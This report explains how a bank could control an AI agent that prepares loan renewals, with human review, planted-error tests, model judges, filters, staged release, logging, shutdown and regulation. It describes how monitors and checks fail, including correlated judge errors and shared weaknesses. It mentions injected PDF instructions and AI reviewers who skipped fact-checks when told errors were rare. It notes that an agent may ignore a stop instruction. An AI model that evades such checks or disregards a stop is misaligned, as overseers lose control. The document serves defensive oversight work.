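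Reviewers are unlikely to use their right to reject an output if doing so is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If approving a memo takes one click and rejecting it requires a page of explanation, the bank should expect reviewers to approve flawed memos.

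Pay can have a similar effect. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers used an AI system's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations, which could reveal that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers. A bank that pays officers by the number of memos they clear gives them a reason not to look for faults.

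### How well people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

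*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts who made their own estimate before they saw the AI system's advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI system's side of a medical threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The 38 new mistakes amount to about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right.

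Human review did not prevent discrimination when Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. Using the fair system did reduce gender bias, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

How well reviewers correct an error can also depend on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either an AI system or a colleague had given it. When the score was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" left after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger if they had been told the score came from AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.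 When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. If credit officers behave the same way, the borrowers most at risk are creditworthy ones whose income the agent has understated.

People also miss errors without a machine advising them. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents and asked two second-year finance students to find them in a sample of 100. The students found 61% of the simple errors, such as impossible dates, but only 44% of those that required reasoning, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table. Credit officers should do better than students, but professionals miss errors too. AB Magazine, a publication for accountants, mentions invented citations in reports by Deloitte and KPMG that a manual check of the sources would have caught.

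However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The radiologists are an exception, but the survey is a good reason not to apply a figure from online workers to credit officers.

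*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses data on actual loans from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. A scoring model recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the decision. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit under the model's terms, and found that officers added value on average.

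Credit officers added more value when they used information that the model lacked, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. They added less when they asked again for figures the model had already processed. They also added less at peak hours and around holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of fatigue. The estimate covers only approved loans, and the model was not a language model. Still, the findings suggest that a credit officer's time is better spent phoning a borrower about its unsold stock than recalculating a ratio.

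Reviewers' experience also seems to matter. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when an AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even outputs it had marked as uncertain. Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026) reports research on auditors who discounted sound AI-based advice because it threatened their sense of their own skills.

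### The staffing sum

Reviewing 400 memos a month takes 133 hours at 20 minutes each, or 40 hours at six minutes each. Suppose 20 of the memos contain a material error and reviewers catch 70% of those, which may be optimistic given the results above. Reviewers would then catch 14 errors and miss 6. If the earlier checks remove 12 of the 20 errors, reviewers face only 8 and miss about 2.

That assumes reviewers are as good at finding the remaining 8 as at finding the original 20. They may not be, because code removes wrong figures and broken rules, which are fairly easy to see, and leaves omissions and poor judgements.

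A shorter review will probably also catch fewer errors. The table below assumes that a 20-minute review catches 70% of errors and a six-minute review catches 40%. In the last row, the bank gives the longer review to the 100 riskiest memos, which contain 6 of the 8 errors.

| Review | Hours a month | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for every memo | 133 | 2.4 |
| 6 minutes for every memo | 40 | 4.8 |
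| 20 minutes for the riskiest 100, 6 for the rest | 63 | 3.0 |

On these figures, reviewing every memo for 20 minutes instead of six takes 93 more hours and stops 2.4 more errors, or about 39 hours per additional error stopped. That is worthwhile if an error could lead to a bad $2 million loan. The mixed arrangement achieves three-quarters of the improvement in a quarter of the extra time, but only if the bank can identify the risky memos.

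The bank should also count the hours spent reviewing outputs when it works out what the agent saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. In that case, the bank would do better to have a person prepare the documents.

### When errors become rare

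Better checks make the reviewer's job duller. If four officers share 8 faulty memos a month, each sees about two among roughly a hundred memos. Hall argues that people who check something every day and find nothing wrong will stop paying attention. Bankers seem to share this worry. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals reported by American Banker, 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, making it the most common answer.

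Reviewers may check less when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers on a set of drafts, 30% of which had errors. Reviewers told the true rate looked up the facts in all 40 of their reviews. Those told the rate was 3% looked up nothing in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, compared with none in the first group. Human reviewers may react differently, but a bank that tells its officers how accurate the agent is could have the same problem.

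Planting errors in AI outputs can show how often reviewers catch them. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests doing this from time to time and sharing the results anonymously with the team. He also recommends rotating reviewers and auditing real outputs for errors that reviewers missed. The article gives no results from a bank that has tried these measures.

The loan bank could plant 30 errors among a quarter's 1,200 memos. The errors should include missing facts as well as wrong figures. If officers found 21 of the 30, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 83%. The software must hold each altered memo after the officer's decision and restore the correct version, so that no planted error can reach the loan system.

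Even so, the result may make reviewers look better than they are, since *Counting the Bandages* notes that planted defects can overstate detection. Artificial errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, and planting 30 would more than double the 24 errors that officers would otherwise face in a quarter, which may keep them more alert. That alertness is welcome, but it lasts only as long as the planting does. A second, slower reading of some signed memos would show what officers miss in ordinary work.

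### Model judges

A model judge can read all 400 memos in an afternoon without tiring. The case for using one rests partly on how often models agree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites 2023 research in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. But that research tested choosing the better of two answers, which is easier than finding a fault in a document.

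Results on that harder task are mixed. In a small English set of 56 financial documents, He and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught 50% of the planted errors, and 57% of its reports were right. A model got credit only if it named the correct type of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to current models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. That is discouraging for the loan bank, because leaving out the auditor's doubts is also an omission.

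Depending on the model, judges can also favour the first answer, a longer answer, or one from their own model family for reasons unrelated to quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of two answers and found that a small model changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12–15% for stronger models. The order of answers matters little when a judge reads one memo, but padding could make that memo look thorough.

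A bigger problem for a lender is that the judge and the loan agent can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. A judge built on a model similar to the loan agent's may therefore misread the same column of the accounts and approve the memo. Buying the judge from another supplier helps less than a lender might hope, because models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

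Adding judges has the same weakness. A common formula gives the number of independent judges that n judges with correlated errors are worth, where ρ is the correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated error correlations of 0.66–0.71 among judges from one model family and 0.94–0.97 among judges from another. At a correlation of 0.7, five judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Using judges from different families did not by itself make their errors independent.

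This seems to conflict with Litvak's result, in which pooling raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, but Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it. A jury takes a majority vote, so it discards errors that only one judge noticed. Pooling every objection also collects every false alarm, which Litvak did not measure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) counted false alarms in a test of AI-written code. The models that detected the most planted defects also rejected the most sound changes, although most of their objections to those changes were about real weaknesses.

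For the loan agent, a judge is most useful when it has its own copy of the evidence and a narrow question, such as whether the memo leaves out a doubt raised in the auditor's report. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on financial applications, recommends calibrating judges against expert-marked cases and sending strong disagreements to an expert instead of averaging them. The bank already has 200 expert-marked cases from its accuracy tests.

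A judge and a person can also weaken each other. An officer who sees "no faults found" may skip the auditor's report. The bank could show the officer only the judge's objections, or run the judge after the officer has decided and reopen the memo if the judge finds a fault. The bank should not let the judge release memos alone until it has used planted errors to find out what the judge misses.

### Filters on outgoing text

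Emails to borrowers need a different check, because the danger is often a true statement that should not leave the bank. A filter scans the final text just before the email is sent and passes it, removes part of it or holds it for a person to review.

Confidential data are easier to detect because account and tax numbers have fixed formats that code can recognise. The filter can also look for other clients' names and for restricted values in the borrower's file, such as its risk grade. It should check attachments and file names as well.

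Prohibited advice has no fixed format. FINOS describes a customer-service system that is authorised to give only general account information but starts giving investment advice. For the loan agent, the equivalent would be promising credit. "Your line should be fine for another year" contains no forbidden word, so to detect such promises the bank would need a model trained on examples of both promises and harmless updates.

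Both kinds of filter make mistakes. A client called Summit will trigger false alarms whenever someone mentions a summit, and a filter can miss "we rate you near the bottom of our scale," which reveals a risk grade without stating it. Automatic deletion can make an output more misleading. If the agent writes "We expect to renew the line. This is not a promise," a filter that removes the sentence containing "promise" leaves the borrower with a stronger assurance. Removing an account number is usually safe, but the filter should hold doubtful sentences for an analyst to review.

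### The dispute over human review

Regulators and firms place different weight on human review. Ruppert's list of risks for FINRA begins with agents that act "without human validation and approval". At the U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Strategy and Governance* (2026), some participants asked for updated expectations about human review of agents. A month later, in April, participants at the Treasury's *Roundtable on Value Generation and Efficiency* (2026) noted difficulties in applying human-in-the-loop practices to agents. Firms were turning to risk limits, scenario analysis and real-time monitoring, sometimes carried out by other AI agents.

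FINRA's concern is easy to justify when an action is large or can't be undone. If nobody reads the email containing a competitor's file before it is sent, monitoring can only detect the disclosure afterwards. A person may also know something that no system records, as the loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study did.

The participants in April also have a point, because nobody could carefully review all of the loan agent's 10,000 monthly tool calls, and an agent that screens card payments has to decide faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues, who want more effective human oversight, accept that long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need. A limit on payment size works just as well when staff are tired or out of practice.

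Neither document shows how well its preferred controls work. Ruppert gives no failure rates, and his post creates no new rules. The Treasury's summary names no firms and reports no results, and many attendees wanted less prescriptive regulation. Hall adds that firms will always have a commercial reason to remove the human reviewer, since running both agents and people costs more than running agents alone.

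The disagreement is narrower for credit memos, which the April participants named as a valuable use of AI. A renewal takes weeks, so an officer has time to read the evidence and call the borrower. The agent can send standard requests for missing papers within fixed limits, with a sample reviewed. If a test with planted errors showed that officers caught only one in five, the bank would be spending 133 hours a month on reviews that caught few errors. It would need to change the review, or lower the amount the agent may propose, before relying on officers' signatures for a $2 million loan.

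## Launching, monitoring and accounting for the agent

Even after the loan agent passes its tests and officers catch enough planted errors for the bank to rely on their review, the bank should hand over the work gradually. It has tested most of its controls one at a time, on invented borrowers or finished files, and doesn't yet know how they work together on live renewals.

### A release in four stages

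| Stage | What the agent does | What the bank can learn | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Prepares a quarter's 1,200 finished renewals in a sealed copy | Error rates, and how many memos the checks hold | The agent meets every limit the bank set beforehand |
| Alongside staff | Prepares all 400 of a month's renewals, but its emails go to a folder and officers never see its memos | How it copes with late documents, slow systems and untidy live records | Analysts have explained every serious difference from their own memos |
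| Small live share | Prepares 20 renewals a month that officers use | How borrowers and officers respond to its work | Three months without a serious incident |
| Expansion | Prepares 100 renewals a month, then 400 | Whether the checks and reviewers cope with the volume | The agent meets the same limits at each step |

The second stage cannot test a whole renewal, because no borrower receives the agent's emails or replies to them. When the agent and an analyst disagree, a third person should settle the difference, as in the accuracy tests.

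For the live share, the bank might draw 20 renewals at random from loans below $500,000. This limits the damage from a mistake, but the results then apply only to small loans. The sample is also too small to measure rare errors. Even if none of the 20 renewals has a serious error, the true error rate could be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would require 300 renewals without a serious error, which would take fifteen months at 20 a month or three months at 100. The bank should therefore estimate its error rates mainly from the earlier stages and use the live share to look for kinds of fault that a test copy can't produce.

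The bank should also decide in advance what would move the agent back a stage. If even one client file is stolen, the agent should return to the sealed copy, while a rise in held memos might only delay the expansion. A named owner should sign each step. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes a similar arrangement in a framework for its examiners. The framework suggests approvals at meaningful points in a system's life and a new risk assessment after any material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

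### How the checks add up

Suppose three checks examine every memo, and the bank holds the memo if any of them objects. Each check wrongly flags 3% of sound memos. If their false alarms are independent, the share of sound memos held is

1 − (1 − 0.03)³ = 8.7%

If nearly all of the 400 monthly memos are sound, analysts will have to clear about 35 false alarms a month, assuming the three checks raise them independently. The number would be 12 if the checks always flagged the same sound memos and 36 if they never flagged the same one.

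It makes a far larger difference to security. If each check misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, all three miss 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the same attacks defeat all three, the joint figure is 10%, no better than one check alone. For the cases in between, let s be the share of attacks that defeat every check through a common weakness, and m the share of the remaining attacks that each check misses independently:

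missed by all three = s + (1 − s) × m³

| Attacks that exploit a shared weakness (s) | Missed by each check | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.0% |

A shared weakness that affects only one attack in a hundred makes the combined miss rate about ten times higher. The loan agent's checks could easily have such a weakness. If a model judge, a support check and an injection filter all receive their text from the same PDF software, and that software drops a footnote, none of them can catch a problem in the footnote. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) makes the related point that the combined risk of conventional models depends partly on the assumptions, data and methods they share.

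The bank can test whether the three checks share a weakness by running the same 300 attacks through each and counting those that pass all three. If the checks failed independently, an average of 0.3 attacks would get through, and three or more would do so by chance in fewer than one test in 200. If 12 get through, the checks share a weakness, and adding another of the same kind would help little. Replacing one of the three with a comparison against the borrower's filed accounts would probably help more, at least with false figures.

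The bank could also hold a memo only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, that would cut false alarms from 35 a month to about one but raise the share of attacks missed from 0.1% to 2.8%. Reviewing 35 false alarms at ten minutes each takes less than six hours a month, so holding a memo when any one check flags it is worth the extra review time here.

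### What to log

When a memo turns out to be wrong, the bank needs to establish what the agent read, what it did and who agreed to it.

| What to record | Entry for the furniture maker's renewal | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The loan agent, working for a named analyst | Whose rights the agent used |
| Versions | Model name returned by the provider; versions of the instructions and gateway rules | Whether a change came before the fault |
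| Inputs | The second PDF of the accounts, with its fingerprint | What the agent read |
| Tool calls | A proposed limit of $2 million, after the coverage calculation | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Refusals | A query for another borrower's file | Whether something may have misled the agent |
| Approvals | The exact email text the analyst released, and when | What the analyst agreed to |

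A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its code no longer matches the original fingerprint. Using fingerprints lets the bank keep one copy of each PDF in its document store without putting another in the log.

The gateway should write the log to a system that the agent cannot change. Even a full log doesn't guarantee that the bank can repeat a run, because the model's output varies and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

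The log holds confidential material. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework covers data a system creates through prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data a bank supplies. The bank should therefore restrict who can read the log and set a date for deleting each kind of entry, unless the law requires the bank to keep that entry longer.

### Signals that should raise an alarm

Some events justify an alarm the first time they happen. The bank should stop a renewal if the agent queries an unrelated borrower's file during it, and hold all new renewals if an unfamiliar model name appears. An email that leaves the bank without a matching entry in the gateway's log is worse, because it means the agent or someone else has bypassed the gateway.

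Other signals are changes in a rate. If the three checks normally hold 35 of 400 memos, chance alone will move the count from month to month. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is

√(400 × 0.087 × 0.913) ≈ 5.6

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations from its average, which here means below 18 or above 52. Low counts matter as much as high ones because a check may have stopped running after an update. The bank can monitor tool calls per renewal, refusals, cost per case and analysts' corrections in the same way.

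The bank should also track the rates by industry and document type, because totals can hide a fault that affects one group of borrowers. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. If the agent runs overnight when nobody is reading alerts, the bank should either have staff on duty to read them or let the gateway pause the agent automatically.

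### Stopping the agent halfway through a task

The bank should not stop the agent by sending it an instruction, because the model may not follow it. The stop has to take effect in the software around the model:

1. The gateway refuses all new tool calls.
2. The credential broker cancels the agent's access tokens, including those of any helpers.
3. The software ends the running sessions and holds queued emails and automatic retries.
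4. The bank saves the logs and the state of each renewal before anyone restarts or repairs anything.

Stopping the agent is hardest when a tool call is already in progress. If the agent has told the email tool to send an email and the stop arrives before the tool confirms sending, staff should check the mail server to see whether the email went out instead of sending it again. Giving each action a unique number also helps, because the email tool can then recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

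The bank needs separate ways to stop one renewal, one tool and every agent. If only the email tool is faulty, analysts may still want the memos. Any analyst should be able to trigger a stop, but only the agent's owner should be able to lift it. Almazora notes that FINRA includes clear shutdown authority among the practices it suggests in its report for 2027.

The bank should practise stopping the agent and time how long it takes. At the call rate in the ledger incident that Churchill described, an agent would make about 1,250 more calls if staff took five minutes to find the right password.

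### Reversing the agent's work and carrying on without it

After a stop, the bank uses the log to find every renewal the fault could have affected. If a faulty update arrived on Tuesday, the search covers every memo the agent wrote with the new version, including those officers have already signed. If the cause was a planted instruction, the search should also cover any saved notes or memos that may contain a copy of it, because the agent could read it again next year.

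Staff can withdraw a draft or a proposed limit, and perhaps lower a booked limit if the loan agreement allows it. After a wrong email, the bank has to contact the recipient. If a client's data have left the bank, it also has to contact the client and perhaps the authorities. Corrections should appear as new entries beside the old ones, so an investigator can still see what the officer saw.

Borrowers still need renewals during an outage. Suppose an analyst takes three hours to prepare one by hand. If 200 renewals fall due for preparation during a two-week outage, four analysts working 75 hours each can finish only 100. The bank should start with the credit lines that expire soonest and might grant short extensions for the rest. Most can wait if work normally begins sixty days before expiry, but a second two-week outage would be much harder to handle.

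Analysts also need to stay in practice, which they can do by preparing 20 renewals a month by hand throughout the year. This also gives the bank a current comparison for the agent's work. Once the agent is back in use, it should start with a small share of the renewals again, because clearing the backlog at double speed would overload the officers who review its memos.

*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how US and European regulators are scrutinising agents, security safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework says that for more autonomous or consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend the system, continue the work and repair the harm.

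### What supervisors require and what they only suggest

**US banks.** The agencies' revised model risk guidance, SR 26-2 (17 April 2026), does not cover the loan agent because its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it probably does not cover the code that recalculates coverage either. It would cover a conventional statistical model that predicts defaults, even if the agent only looks up that model's score.

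The guidance is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for systems the guidance excludes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic AI therefore remain subject to ordinary risk and governance expectations.

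In July, the agencies were still only planning to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

The OCC's examiner framework of 4 November partly fills the gap. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no requirements,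 and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, since it indicates what an examiner may ask.

By June, US regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

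**United States: brokers.** FINRA's rules bind its member firms whatever technology they use. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists steps firms "may" consider when supervising generative AI, such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and tracking agents' actions.

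The record rules apply to some of what an AI system writes. According to Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, a chatbot's answer may count as correspondence or as a retail or institutional communication, each with its own review and retention duties. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that firms must be able to reconstruct an agent's whole chain of actions. That is sensible practice, but the generative AI section of FINRA's report does not go that far.

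**Singapore.** In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft AI risk guidelines that covered AI agents. The draft proposed that firms keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout its life. The guidelines followed in October 2026. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but how well a firm follows it can affect MAS's view of the firm's risk.

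The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their computer systems, so its duties to manage technology risks, test systems, report major incidents and control suppliers extend to any agent they use. Supplier contracts for important functions must include rights of access and audit, and firms need plans for leaving those suppliers.

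The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The furniture maker is a company, so its renewal would normally fall outside this class, but assessing its owner as a personal guarantor might fall within it. Firms that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must retain the automatic logs they control, generally for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this class, so a lender has to confirm which date applies.

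**United Kingdom.** The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, including the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, in effect since May 2024, are supervisory expectations for banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital. They can extend to AI models.

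| Text | Legal force | Does it cover the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Guidance | No |
| OCC examiner framework | Resource for examiners | Yes |
| FINRA's supervision and record rules | Binding on member firms | Yes, at a brokerage firm |
| FINRA's annual reports | Suggestions | Yes, at a brokerage firm |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidelines that can affect a firm's supervisory assessment | Yes, in the 2025 draft |
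| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding | Yes, as part of the firm's systems |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding once they apply | Only if it assesses individuals |
| UK conduct and accountability rules | Binding | Yes, where the activity is regulated |

### Evidence an examiner could inspect

To find out whether a control works, an examiner needs records from live cases and a way to test the control, because a policy document shows only what the bank intended.

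| Control | Records to inspect | A test the examiner can make |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow map | Dated map with an owner for each tool | Pick a tool in the live gateway and look for it on the map |
| Data limits | Access tokens and refused queries from finished renewals | Request another borrower's file in the test copy |
| Tool-call limits | Gateway rules and their history of changes | Request a fourth email in one renewal |
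| Prompt-injection tests | Attacks, pass marks set beforehand, and every run, including failures | Plant a new instruction in a PDF |
| Checks of tool calls in context | Rules on where values may come from; calls held and what analysts decided | Put a new email address in the borrower's accounts |
| Accuracy and consistency tests | Answer key, errors by type, confidence intervals | Re-mark ten memos independently |
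| Source attribution | Citation precision and recall | Trace one ratio back to the page and version |
| Deterministic checks | Each rule's source paragraph and test cases | Enter coverage of 1.24 where the policy requires 1.25 |
| Review of outputs | Rejected memos and results from planted errors | Ask an officer to explain a signed decision |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Alarms, responses and times from the last drill | Ask an analyst to stop a test renewal |

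The examiner should choose the cases, because otherwise the bank could prepare a few perfect files. A record with no refusals also needs an explanation. If the gateway has allowed all of the agent's 10,000 calls, the agent may have followed every rule, or the rules may never have been switched on.

### Agents inside bought-in software

Many firms will buy an agent as part of a larger product, such as a loan-processing system. The supplier may keep its instructions to the model secret and change the model without notice, but the buyer is still responsible. US agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September 2026, under which banks would remain liable for regulated banking activities that suppliers perform, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is non-binding and open for comment until 16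 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies' 2023 guidance remains in place until they finish the new version.

A contract can recover some of the missing information and control. The bank should ask for:

- the name of the model and of every subcontractor that receives the bank's data;
- notice of changes to the model, instructions or tools, with time to test them first;
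- logs of tool calls, refusals and approvals in a format the bank can search;
- a test copy that runs the same version as the live service, and permission to attack it;
- prompt notice of security incidents and help in investigating them;
- a switch that stops the agent from the bank's side, and the return of the bank's records when the contract ends.

If the supplier won't reveal its instructions to the model, the bank could ask for an independent assessor to read them. Even a helpful supplier may not know that the company behind its model has changed something, so the bank also needs its own tests. When a supplier keeps the code of a conventional model secret, SR 26-2 recommends monitoring the model's results, and the same method works for an agent. Every Monday, the bank could send the product 40 invented renewals with known answers. If the agent misread four files that it had read correctly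 for ten weeks, the bank would have good reason to pause new renewals and ask the supplier what had changed. The bank should vary names and layouts so that the supplier can't tune the product to the test.

Such tests show changes in behaviour but rarely the cause, and they can miss a change that affects only unusual borrowers. They also can't show what the agent does with data inside the supplier's systems. If the product copies every client's file into a shared index, the bank can't detect this from a correct memo. The bank depends on the contract, audits and sending less data to limit this risk.

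The bank can still apply its own controls where the product connects to the bank's systems. It can issue a token for one borrower's file, route the product's calls through its own gateway, recalculate coverage from the filed accounts and have an officer review the memo. But it can't label text by origin inside the supplier's software or fix the agent's plan in advance.

Large suppliers may refuse some of these terms. According to the American Fintech Council (2026), a trade-group report in May asked supervisors to accommodate the practical limits that banks face with dominant suppliers, including AI providers. Those limits are real, but they don't reduce the risk of using an agent the bank can't monitor. If the supplier offers neither logs nor notice of changes, the bank can still use the product to draft memos from a single borrower's file, with the bank's own software sending the emails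 and its staff proposing the credit limits.
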